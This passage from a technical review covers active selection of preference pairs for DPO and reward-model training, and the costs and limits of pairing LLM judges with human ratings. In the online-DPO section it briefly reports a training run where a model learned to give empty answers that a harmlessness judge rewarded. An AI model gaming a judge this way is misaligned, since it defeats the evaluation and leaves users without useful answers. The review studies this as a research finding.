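where zᵀH⁻¹z measures the current uncertainty about the pair. Suppose earlier votes have provided four units of information about how people value length and one unit about how they value a friendly tone. An evenly matched pair that differs by one unit in length multiplies the determinant by 1.06, and one that differs by one unit in tone multiplies it by 1.25, so the design picks the tone pair. But if 95% of people would choose the same answer in the tone pair, its multiplier falls to 1.05 and the design picks the length pair.

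Branislav Kveton and colleagues adapted D-optimal design to DPO in 2025. Lin and colleagues' ActiveDPO is closely related. It represents each answer by the gradient of the language model's implicit reward, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the answer's score. The method compresses each gradient to 8,192 numbers and picks the pairs whose gradients differ most from those of pairs already labelled. It omits the factor p(1 − p). In each round, the language model wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, making 3,000 pairs, and a reward model labelled the 50 pairs that ActiveDPO chose. Across three language models and two tasks, ActiveDPO generally led to higher average rewards than random selection and two older rules, though in one of the six cases its lead had disappeared by the last round. The same reward model labelled the pairs and gave the final scores.

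Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal design and related methods choose pairs by how uncertain the estimates are, regardless of whether that uncertainty leaves the winner in doubt. If a pair's estimated score difference is 2.0 ± 1.5, the first answer is almost certainly better. If the estimate is 0.3 ± 0.8, either could be better, even though the range is narrower. Their greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from the uncertainty, which gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, and selects the pair with the highest result. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a score difference of 1 and one with a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based only on uncertainty needs on the order of 10,000 votes (100/0.1²) to identify every winner, while theirs needs on the order of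 200 (100 + 1/0.1²).

That rule spends most of its votes on near-ties, which makes sense if the goal is to predict the winner of every pair. DPO has a different goal, to make the language model write better answers, and a near-tie offers little to improve. Let p be the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, and let q be the probability that the language model's own implicit reward currently gives to A winning. Working through the DPO formula, the average push towards A from one vote is proportional to

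p − q

Before training, q is one half for every pair, so the push equals the preference margin δ:

| Split of votes | Information, p(1 − p) | Average push at the start, δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 75/25 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 95/5 | 0.0475 | 0.45 |

The two columns always move in opposite directions, because p(1 − p) = 0.25 − δ². Votes on a 50/50 pair push the model one way as often as the other, so on average they do not change which answer it favours. They can still help train a reward model, which has to learn that the two answers are equally good.

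Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, use the margin to choose prompts. They generate five answers to each prompt, use a reward model to predict p for every pair, and average δ². They favor prompts for which this average, the *preference variance*, is high. By the identity above, it equals 0.25 minus the average information, so these are the prompts whose comparisons give the least information on average. They also prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so a prompt with a variance near zero cannot change the model much.

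In their experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance beat training on a random half, but by only 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2.0 with its correction for length. In another test, the top 10% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with rated answers, gave a score of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. There was no random 10% for comparison, so a smaller dataset might have done as well however they had chosen it. The paper describes UltraFeedback's labels as human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe them as the work of a model judge. (When votes serve to rank models instead of training one, choosing prompts has limits that a later section explains.)

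### Thirty models and a search for wide gaps

Melikidze and colleagues also used the UltraFeedback prompts but generated new answers with 30 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 answers. The judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average won. In a separate check on AlpacaEval, this judge agreed with people 62.7% of the time.

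The rules rely on an epistemic neural network with 20 heads, like the ones in the previous section, which gives each answer a range of plausible scores. It learns from the judge's verdicts after every 64 prompts. Take four answers with these ranges:

| Answer | Plausible scores |
|---|---|
| A | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| C | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| D | −2.3 to −1.7 |

Double Thompson sampling draws a random score for each answer from its range and picks the highest, then draws again to pick a different answer. Here it always compares A with B. MaxMinLCB picks the answer with the best worst-case chance of beating its toughest rival and compares it with that rival, which also gives A and B. InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain, here C and D, even though both are probably poor.

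The team's two new rules select for a large difference in quality. *Double reversed Thompson sampling* (DRTS) picks the answer with the highest score in one set of random draws and the answer with the lowest score in another, so it compares A or B with D. DeltaUCB uses no random draws. It subtracts the bottom of one answer's range from the top of another's and picks the pair with the largest difference, here A and D, at 2.2 − (−2.3) = 4.5.

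They built on the *delta learning hypothesis* (Geng and colleagues, 2025), which holds that the difference in quality between two training answers matters more than how good either one is. DeltaQwen, an existing method based on this hypothesis, always treats an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, without asking a judge.

The researchers used the pairs from each rule to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model through DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The DPO column gives the average gain over the untrained model on four benchmarks covering maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. RewardBench 2 tests reward models. Gains are in percentage points.

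| Rule | Answers judged per prompt | Gap in judge's ratings | Gain after DPO | Gain on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Best of four against another of the four | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| Best of 30 against worst (MaxMin) | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
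| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

After DPO, models gained more than 11 points when the rule that chose their training pairs left a rating gap above 1.5 between winners and losers, and less than 5 points when the gap was below 1. Double Thompson sampling found excellent answers, but its winners averaged 4.86 and its losers 4.58, so the model could learn little from the contrast. All three older active rules did worse than random pairs. DRTS beat random pairs on all four benchmarks, though more than half of its lead came from AlpacaEval, where scores vary much more than on the other three.

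The results for reward models are less clear. InfoMax did about as well as random selection, and DeltaQwen did far worse than either. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that DeltaQwen's pairs lack variety because they always come from the same two models. DRTS and DeltaUCB beat random selection, but the team tuned the active rules' settings on the same benchmarks, and random selection had none to tune. In five repeat runs, DRTS averaged 27.7 points on RewardBench 2 and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as random selection's 27.8. The drop may be partly due to the repeats using settings tuned for DPO. After DPO, the repeats averaged gains of 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB, still more than double the gain from random pairs.

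Changing the training method affected the ranking more than repeating the runs did. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not compare the model with its earlier version, random pairs gained 16.6 points and DRTS 18.1, and the standard deviation between repeat runs was about 1.5. Random pairs with SimPO did better than DRTS with DPO, so a project that already had 60,000 labels would have gained more from changing its training method than from choosing its pairs. DRTS also reached its best results with far fewer labels under SimPO, so choosing pairs would still help a project that could collect only a few thousand.

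### Online training with one model's answers

Oh and colleagues tested selecting comparisons in online DPO, where the answers come from the model being trained. They used four models with 1.7 billion to 7 billion parameters and three sets of 10,000 examples, two from Anthropic's data on harmlessness and helpfulness and one from UltraFeedback. The judges were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and three reward models: the weak DeBERTa, the strong Skywork and the safety-focused Beaver.

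They compared random pairs with one active rule, modelled on Muldrew and colleagues' method. The rule first picks the prompts with the highest *entropy*, meaning those where the model spreads its probability over many different answers. To estimate it, the model writes M answers to a prompt, and the rule computes

entropy ≈ −(1/M) × (sum of the logarithms of the answers' probabilities)

As printed, the formula does not divide by answer length, so it also favours prompts that lead to long answers. Among the selected prompts, the rule then picks the answer pairs with the largest *reward margin*, the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards in DPO.

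There were 27 combinations of task, judge and model, nearly all with three runs per method. Random selection had the higher average win rate against the starting model in 17 of them and the active rule in ten. The researchers also measured the change in accuracy on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. These are some of the results:

| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
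|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |

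Random selection beat active selection in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge. The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, had a win rate between 49% and 52% after training with active selection, so the training had hardly improved it.

Active selection did best where training with random pairs sometimes collapsed. With the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection, with a standard deviation of 15.90. One run that lost about 28 points and two that barely changed would produce those figures. Oh and colleagues show such a collapse in one training run with this model and judge, where answers shrank from about 206 characters to nothing while the win rate rose above 70%. The judge presumably scored empty answers well because they are harmless.

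Active selection prevented the collapse in both of Gemma-2B's rows in the table, but it does not reliably prevent large losses. Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. One of those three is the table's last row, where random pairs caused no damage. If each large fall came from a single bad run, the difference is six runs against three out of about 80, which could easily be chance. Replacing the judge would be a more direct remedy, since average accuracy never fell by as much as one point with a GPT-5 judge.

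### Why the studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the pool of answers. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones, while one model's answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality. Melikidze and colleagues tested how much this matters by running DRTS with smaller pools:

| Models in the pool | Gain after DPO |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
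| 15 largest | 1.7 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |

The 15 largest models had few wide gaps between them, so a rule that selects pairs with wide gaps gained less there than random pairs from the full pool. Ten models of mixed size kept most of the benefit. But a narrow pool cannot be the whole explanation, because in the previous section's study that found a tenfold saving, choosing pairs also helped when all the answers came from one model.

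The selection rules also differ. DRTS and the active rule in Oh and colleagues' study both select pairs of answers with a large gap between them. DRTS measures this gap with a separate reward model's estimates of quality, whereas Oh and colleagues' rule uses the language model's implicit reward, which measures how far training has already moved the model towards one answer and away from the other. Before the first update, the model is identical to its starting version, so every implicit-reward gap is zero and the rule has no basis for choosing between pairs.

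Later in training, a large margin often means that the model has already learned the preference. Suppose 95% of people prefer A. If the model's implicit reward gives A a 50% chance, the average push from a vote is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. If it gives A a 90% chance, the push is only 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Choosing the pairs with the largest margins can therefore produce the smallest updates, except where the model is confidently wrong. Lin and colleagues explain the uneven results of Muldrew's rule in much the same way. Early in training, many large margins are mistakes and correcting them helps, but later most of them are right and the labels only confirm them.

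Random selection was also a stronger baseline in online DPO than in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Even a random pair in online DPO consists of new answers from the current model, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* fixed its answers before training began, and many of its random pairs were between two good answers.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Melikidze and colleagues tested models after different numbers of labels, so they could see how many labels a rule saved. Oh and colleagues gave both methods the same number of labels and compared only the final models. If a rule helped a model learn faster at first but the model finished at the same level, their results would show no advantage. Their win rates also came from the same kind of judge that labelled the training data, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* relied mainly on separate benchmarks.

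The measure also matters in Cercola and colleagues' own experiment, which tested the reward model's accuracy but not whether a better reward model led to a better language model. They estimated the uncertainty in only the reward model's last layer, which has about 512 parameters, and used it to choose pairs of answers from Pythia-70M, a very small language model. After 1,400 choices by a simulated annotator, the reward model correctly predicted 59.7% of new choices with their best setting and 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs. With 3,500 choices the scores were 63.5% and 54.9%, but each came from a single run. The score for random pairs fell despite two and a half times as much data, so single runs probably vary too much to show the size of the benefit.

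### Counting the labels

*ActiveUltraFeedback* claims to need one-sixth of the data, measured in prompts with a labelled pair (10,000 instead of 60,000). Measured in answers that a judge has to rate, the saving depends on the baseline. DRTS needs 20,000 ratings for 10,000 prompts. For 60,000 prompts, random pairs need 120,000 ratings (6 times as many), the best-of-four rule 240,000 (12 times), and MaxMin 1.8 million (90 times). DRTS saves no ratings compared with DeltaQwen, which needs none and had the highest score after DPO.

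If people compared answers instead of rating them one by one, each random or DRTS pair would take one comparison. Finding the best of four answers would take three comparisons, and finding both the best and the worst of 30 answers would take 43, even if nobody made a mistake.

The sixfold saving also applies only to DPO. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset, a saving of one-third. The sixfold figure may also leave out some labels that the selection rule used. Melikidze and colleagues describe the smaller training sets as subsets of the finished datasets. If those subsets were random, the rule chose some of their pairs using labels outside the subset, and a project that stopped at 10,000 labels would have had a rule trained on fewer labels. The rule also started from an existing reward model that scored well on general topics, and a project in a specialised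 field may not have a comparable model.

### When choosing pays for itself

With random selection, a project pays for its labels and for the computation to generate answers. With active selection, it pays for fewer labels and more computation. Active selection is cheaper for the same result when

labels saved × price per label > extra computation

Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating 30 answers for every prompt took 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. To make their experiments easier to repeat, they had the judge rate every answer in advance, so they did not save any judging themselves. A project that judged only the selected pairs would have these costs, rounding the dataset to 60,000 prompts:

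| | Random pairs | DRTS |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| Answers per prompt | 2 | 30 |
| GPU-hours for answers | 40 | 100 |
| GPU-hours for selection | 0 | 5 |
| Labelled pairs | 60,000 | 10,000 |

DRTS uses 65 more GPU-hours and 50,000 fewer labels. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the extra computation costs $131, so choosing comparisons saves money if a label costs more than about a quarter of a cent. For a reward model with 40,000 chosen pairs, the extra computation costs $763 and saves 20,000 labels, which raises the break-even price to 3.8 cents per label. These figures leave out the cost of training, which also falls with fewer pairs.

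The next table uses three prices: the cost of running the Qwen judge on both answers at $2 per GPU-hour, what Dubois and colleagues paid for a simulated annotator in 2023, and Lambert's lower figure for a human preference.

| Price per label | Net saving, DPO | Net saving, reward model |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0013 (Qwen judge) | −$64 | −$736 |
| $0.006 (simulated annotator) | $169 | −$643 |
| $1 (person) | $49,869 | $19,237 |

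*ActiveUltraFeedback* would therefore spend more on generating extra answers than it saved on labeling with its own automated judge, even with the full sixfold reduction in labels. The cost of the extra computation would hardly matter if people did the labeling.

The same is true of the 20.2-fold slowdown in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. A cycle took 8.95 seconds with random selection and 180.93 with active selection, a difference of about ten cents at $2 per GPU-hour. If each cycle covers 64 labels and people provide them at $1 each, saving one label per cycle would cover the extra compute cost ten times over. At $0.0013 per label, all 64 cost less than nine cents, so active selection could not pay for itself even if it made every label unnecessary. The main obstacle to using active selection with human judges is that Oh and colleagues found it saved no labels, so it would not recover its compute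 cost at any price per label.

Neither study used human judges, so the savings in the last row of the table depend on people's choices working as well as the Qwen judge's. Wide gaps should help, since people are more consistent when one answer is clearly better. But a model can often identify the better answer in those cases too, as DeltaQwen's results after DPO suggest, and when it can, there is little reason to pay a person to confirm it. Human labels are worth more in fields where the larger model is not reliably better, or where an automated judge tends to repeat the same mistake. The selection loop also has to wait for labels after every 64 prompts, like the online procedures in the previous section, while a random list of 60,000 pairs could go to annotators all at once.

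## Combining a cheap automated rater with costly human ratings

After training a model, developers need to measure how good it is, for example by how often people prefer its answers to a competitor's. This requires averaging many ratings. An automated rater can supply most of them cheaply, but, as with simulated annotators, collecting more ratings does not remove its bias.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that bias can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge model gets 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and developers use its answers as the key for grading two better models. Both models are right wherever the judge is right, and their true scores are 85% and 95%. The weaker model matches the key on the 80% that it and the judge both get right and the 15% that they both get wrong, so it scores 95%. The stronger model matches on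 80% and 5%, so it scores 85%. With real models, the ranking is usually less distorted. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to grade the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ranking changed a lot but did not fully reverse.

The remedy is to have people rate a random subset of the outputs, measure how far off the automated ratings are on that subset, and correct the automated average accordingly. Arun Chaganty and colleagues proposed this for language systems in 2018, but the automated metrics available then were so poor that the method reduced the number of human ratings needed by only about 10%. In 2023 Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues generalized the method as *prediction-powered inference*. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues took into account the cost of each kind of rating and worked out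 how to divide a budget between them.

### Correcting the automated average

Suppose an automated rater approves 70% of 10,000 answers. People rate a random sample of 500 and approve 64%, while the automated rater approves 71% of the same 500. Its approval rate on the sample is seven points too high, so subtracting seven points from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 63%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues use a version that decides item by item. Each item has an automated rating G, and with probability p a person also gives it a rating H. The item then contributes

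G + (H − G) / p if a person rates it, and G if not

and the estimate is the average of these contributions. Averaging over the random decision gives

p × [G + (H − G) / p] + (1 − p) × G = H

The G terms cancel, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the automated rater is. Unbiased means that its expected value equals the average rating people would have given. If people favour long answers, the estimate will reflect that preference.

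A bad rater makes the estimate noisy instead. When p is 0.1, each human rating stands for ten items, so every disagreement between the person and the rater counts ten times. After T items, the expected squared error of the estimate is

(Var − MSE + MSE / p) / T

where Var is the variance of the human ratings and MSE is the mean squared error of the automated ones, the average of (H − G)². If people rate everything, p is 1 and this reduces to Var / T, the usual formula for an average.

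An older correction, borrowed from medical testing, uses the judge's error rates. If a judge passes 90% of good answers, 20% of bad ones and 60% of all answers, the share of good answers is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or 57%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which prediction-powered estimates have lower variance than this correction in large samples. Both methods need fresh human ratings for each model tested, because a judge's errors can differ greatly from one model to another.

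### How many items people should rate

Let a human rating cost c_h and an automated one c_g. The expected cost of T items is T × (c_h p + c_g). Multiplying this by the squared error cancels T and shows how expensive a given accuracy is. Two terms in the product depend on p: c_h p (Var − MSE), which grows as people rate more items, and c_g MSE / p, which shrinks. The product is smallest when they are equal, which gives

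p = √[ (c_g / c_h) × MSE / (Var − MSE) ]

Take a human rating that costs 1, an automated one that costs 0.01, a variance of 0.25 and a mean squared error of 0.10. The best share for people to rate is √(0.01 × 0.10 / 0.15), or about 8%. Other shares compare as follows:

| Share rated by people | Cost per item | Squared error × T | Budget relative to human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.03 | 5.15 | 62% |
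| 5% | 0.06 | 2.15 | 52% |
| 8.2% | 0.09 | 1.37 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.65 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 71% |

The best share halves the budget, and any share from 5% to 20% costs at most a tenth more than the minimum. Rough guesses of the variance and the error are therefore enough to choose the share.

A standard error of two percentage points takes 625 human ratings, which cost $625 at $1 each. The mixture takes 281 human ratings and 3,437 automated ones, for a total of $315. However, it requires generating 3,437 items instead of 625. The extra generation is trivial for short answers but could cost more than the mixture saves for the long data analyses in *DSArena*.

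A cheaper rater helps less and less. At a tenth of a cent per automated rating, the budget falls from 50% to 43%, and even a free rater cannot bring it below

MSE / Var = 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%

A project with a free automated rater can learn the average automated rating exactly. It still needs human ratings to estimate the average gap between human and automated ratings, and that gap varies from item to item. If the automated rater is right on average, the variance of the gap equals the rater's mean squared error, so estimating the average gap takes 40% as many human ratings as estimating the average human rating directly.

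Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend the formula when MSE is below Var × c_h / (c_h + c_g), and otherwise recommend having people rate everything. When automated ratings are expensive, this condition can be met even though human ratings alone would cost less, because it assumes that the project pays for automated ratings either way. If an automated rating in the example cost half as much as a human one, people would rate 58% of the items under the formula, and the total cost would be 39% higher than for human ratings alone. By the same equations, mixing saves money in this example only if an automated rating costs less than about 23% of a human one. An automated rating that costs a cent is far below that limit, but the limit could matter when the "expensive" rater is also a model.

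An automated rater's usefulness also depends on whether it gives yes-or-no verdicts or probabilities. If people approve half of all answers, the variance of their ratings is 0.25. A rater that gives only yes-or-no verdicts and agrees with people 75% of the time also has a mean squared error of 0.25, so the formula makes no use of it. If the rater gave 0.75 instead of yes and 0.25 instead of no, its error would fall to 0.1875, and it could reduce the number of human ratings needed by up to a quarter. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrate the automated ratings in this way on labelled examples before they start, and they adjust the weight given to those ratings after collecting the data.

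### Choosing which items people rate

A fixed rate spends as much human effort on items the rater finds easy as on items it often gets wrong. The active rule instead sets a separate probability for each item:

p(x) = γ × √u(x), up to a maximum of 1

Here u(x) is the rater's expected squared error on item x, and γ depends on the costs and on the variance of the human ratings. An item with nine times the expected squared error is three times as likely to go to a person. When the expected squared error is above a threshold, a person always rates the item. The estimate stays unbiased because each human correction is divided by the item's probability of going to a person.

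Suppose the mean squared error is still 0.10, but half the items are easy, with an expected squared error of 0.02, and half are hard, with 0.18. The rule sends people 3.7% of the easy items and 11.0% of the hard ones. The next table shows what happens if it uses those two rates and the rater's errors turn out differently:

| Actual squared error, "easy" and "hard" items | Budget relative to human ratings alone |
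|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.18, as expected | 41% |
| 0.10 and 0.10, no difference | 66% |
| 0.18 and 0.02, the reverse | 90% |

The fixed rate needs 50% in all three cases. Active selection therefore helps only if some items are harder than others and the automated rater's confidence shows which ones. The rater's confident mistakes are the most damaging, because people seldom rate those items, and when they do, the correction is multiplied by 27.

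Yes-or-no ratings also limit how much difficulty can vary between items. A very accurate rater makes few errors anywhere, so finding the hard items helps little.

Angelopoulos and colleagues estimate u(x) as G × (1 − G), where G is the automated rater's own probability. This estimate is highest at G = 0.5 and zero at G = 0 and G = 1. It can mislead when people may declare a tie, which counts as half a win. G is 0.5 both when the rater predicts a certain tie and when it gives each side an equal chance of winning, but only the second prediction is uncertain.

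### Chatbot Arena and question answering

The main experiment estimated how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1, using 1,073 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two models' answers. The "strong" rater was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rather than the site's human voters. It judged each pair ten times, five times with the answers in each order, and its majority verdict counted as the truth. The weak rater was a smaller model, Gemma-3 4B, trained to predict Gemini's verdicts on other pairs of models.

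The variance, the error and the other settings came from those other pairs. To estimate the win rate with a typical error of five percentage points, the active rule needed about 40% of the budget that the strong rater alone would have needed. A second setting included only the quarter of pairs on which the weak rater was most certain and the quarter on which it was least certain. The active rule needed about 50% there. Its lead over the fixed rate was larger than in the first setting, as the theory predicts, because the pairs differed more in difficulty.

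Without similar data, researchers first have to estimate the settings. In another set of runs, they did this from the strong rater's judgments of the first 200 items. Both rules still beat the strong rater alone, but by less. With 200 ratings the typical error is already at most 3.5 points, so a project that needs only five-point accuracy could stop before using either rule. The start-up phase makes sense only when a project needs a more precise estimate or when later evaluations can reuse the settings.

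In attributed question answering, a system answers a question and cites a document as evidence. Human raters gave a label of 1 if the answer was correct and the document supported it. The weak rater was an 11-billion-parameter model that estimated whether the document supported the answer. After the initial 200 items, both rules beat human ratings alone, but the active rule was barely better than the fixed rate.

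The same was true when the researchers estimated an image classifier's accuracy. On a set of multilingual summaries, the weak rater was so inaccurate that even perfect knowledge of its errors would have saved little. In most of the other tests, perfect knowledge would have saved much more than using the rater's own confidence did. The fixed rate is therefore the safer default, and it requires only the variance and the mean squared error.

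### Why a judge rarely saves more than half

Dorner and colleagues asked how much any correction of this kind can save. For yes-or-no ratings, they proved that no unbiased method using a random sample of human ratings can reduce the number needed by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the automated and the human ratings. For a well-calibrated rater, 1 − ρ² is the same quantity as MSE / Var, so this is the 40% floor in a more general form.

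They then proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's ratings match the true ratings at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds. Such a judge can reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most half, even if it is free and rates an unlimited number of items.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge rejects the 10% of answers that are wrong and mistakenly rejects another 10% that are right. Every answer it accepts is then correct, but half of its rejections are mistaken. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so people still have to supply 56% as many ratings as they would without it. As both accuracies rise together towards 100%, that share falls towards 50%.

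A judge that accepted every answer would also be right 90% of the time, and it would save nothing. Agreement therefore says little about usefulness when most answers are good. If people approve half of the answers and the judge errs equally in both directions, agreement does determine the largest possible saving:

| Agreement with human ratings | 65% | 75% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest saving in human ratings | 9% | 25% | 49% | 81% |

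The first column is close to what Dubois and colleagues found for GPT-4 with a single prompt. Because people disagree, even an excellent judge may have a low correlation with individual votes. A judge with a low correlation can still be worth using. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that a model can be used in evaluation without high agreement, because its ratings only support an estimate based on human ratings.

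The theorem's condition is less meaningful for comparisons between two models. Evenly matched models each win half the time, and any judge that does better than guessing agrees with people more often than that, so the limit of two does not formally apply. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers, the best possible factor with GPT-4 as the judge still never exceeded two, though it came close for some models. On MMLU, with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when the strongest judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. With probabilities instead, it also slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five percentage points less accurate than its judge.

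All these models are old now, but the limit depends only on how good the judge is relative to the model it judges. Developers testing their newest model rarely have a better one to judge it. The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the tested model could save up to three-quarters of the ratings. The theorem also doesn't cover active selection, because it assumes that people rate a random sample.

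### Results with human votes

In 2026 several groups tested whether the more elaborate methods beat simpler ones. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested methods on datasets that already had human labels, revealing each label only when a method selected that item. Their simplest method, *stratified sampling*, sorts the items into ten groups by automated score and has people rate the same share of each group. It then averages the human ratings, weighting each group by its size. With 10,000 answers and 500 human ratings, people would rate 50 answers in each group of 1,000. A random sample might contain 60 from the highest-scoring group and 40 from the lowest, which would make the model look better than it is.

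The next table shows how much this reduced the squared error, with people rating a quarter of the items. The judges were Mistral and Qwen models:

| Human labels | Mistral scores | Qwen scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2,870 items | 7% | 14% |
| AlpacaFarm, 648 items | 18% | 29% |
| HelpSteer3, 2,017 items | 30% | 38% |

Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of ratings, so these are also approximately the shares of human ratings saved. On Chatbot Arena, the savings are far below the 60% that Angelopoulos and colleagues achieved when Gemini supplied the verdicts. The comparison is inexact because their weak rater was specially trained and their method could choose items. But a majority of ten verdicts from one model is much easier to predict than a stranger's vote, so the 60% figure should not be used to plan a study with people. The AlpacaFarm labels average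 several people's votes, which probably explains some of that dataset's larger saving.

Once the sampling was stratified, correcting the average with the automated scores reduced the squared error very little, because both techniques use the same information and stratification had already used most of it. Even the best possible linear correction, which requires knowing all the human labels in advance, reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 5.3%.

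Giving some groups more human ratings than others could help a lot or do real harm. Liu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to set the number of human ratings for each group. Across 19 question-answering systems, the change in squared error ranged from a 50% fall to a 72% rise. In the worst case, the judge gave every answer in the top group an almost 100% probability of being supported, so the rule cut that group's human ratings from 25 to 5. Human raters found only 77% of those answers supported. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests, and making them more extreme increased it in 26.

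How well active methods performed also depended on the baseline. The active method RobustASI beat random sampling within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat plain stratified sampling for only four. An earlier active method beat stratified sampling for seven. Sfyraki and Wang (2026) give another reason for scepticism in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*. They reran an active method that chooses items partly by the rater's uncertainty and partly at a uniform rate. On the method's original test data, a post-election survey, a purely uniform rate gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the standard half-and-half mixture. Three other datasets showed a similar pattern.

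*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with up to 28% less squared error than uniform sampling. Stratification, which is much simpler, might also provide some of that gain.

*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that combines several automated raters with human ones. A very cheap model rates everything, a better model rates a subset to correct the cheap one, and people rate a smaller subset to correct the better one. The method uses the raters' prices and the correlations between their ratings to choose which raters to use on the same items, and how often. It relies mainly on cheap raters when the budget is small and adds better ones as the budget grows. The correlations are usually unknown at first, so a project has to estimate them from a small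 initial sample or earlier data.

### Rankings, intervals and updates

More accurate scores do not guarantee a better ranking. When Liu and colleagues set the number of human ratings per group based on the judge's confidence, 13 of the 19 systems had more accurate scores than when each group received an equal share. But with 100 human ratings per system, this method picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for equal shares. A ranking depends on the differences between systems, so a large error for one strong system can outweigh small improvements for many others.

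Using early ratings to decide where later ones go can also make results look more certain than they are. Suppose the first few human ratings in a group happen to match the automated scores. The group looks settled and gets few further ratings, so the early ones heavily influence its average. In Liu and colleagues' tests, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time when the method pooled all these ratings. Repeatedly checking the results and stopping when they look clear causes a similar problem. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid however often a team checks the results.

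People may also rate the selected items less carefully. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that active methods assume equally reliable labels on every item, although the items these methods select tend to be difficult and raters' effort depends on their pay. The best probability of sending an item to a person is proportional to the square root of the ratio of expected squared error to cost. If a hard item takes four times as long to rate and pays four times as much, the active rule should therefore halve its rate for hard items. In the earlier example, hard items would then be one and a half times as likely as easy ones to go to a person, instead of three times.

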